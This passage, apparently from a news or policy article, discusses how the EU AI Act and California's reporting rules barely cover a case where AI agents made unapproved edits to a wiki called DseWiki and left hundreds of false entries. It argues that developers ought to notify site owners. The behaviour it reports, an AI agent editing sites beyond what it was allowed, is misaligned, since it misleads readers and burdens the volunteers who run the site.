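Reporting laws offer site owners little help. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Both laws focus on severe harm, such as deaths or serious injuries, so developers would probably not have to report a few hundred false encyclopedia entries unless somebody was badly hurt. Neither law generally requires the developer to tell the owner of the affected site.

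In September OpenAI said it was "past time" to define when companies should disclose incidents like the one on DseWiki, and that its promised framework would follow within weeks, NDTV reported. For reference works, the most useful rule would require a developer to notify a site's owner as soon as it learns that its agents have made unapproved changes there, and to supply the account names, internet addresses and times. The developer may have this information in its own records, while a volunteer might need weeks to reconstruct it.
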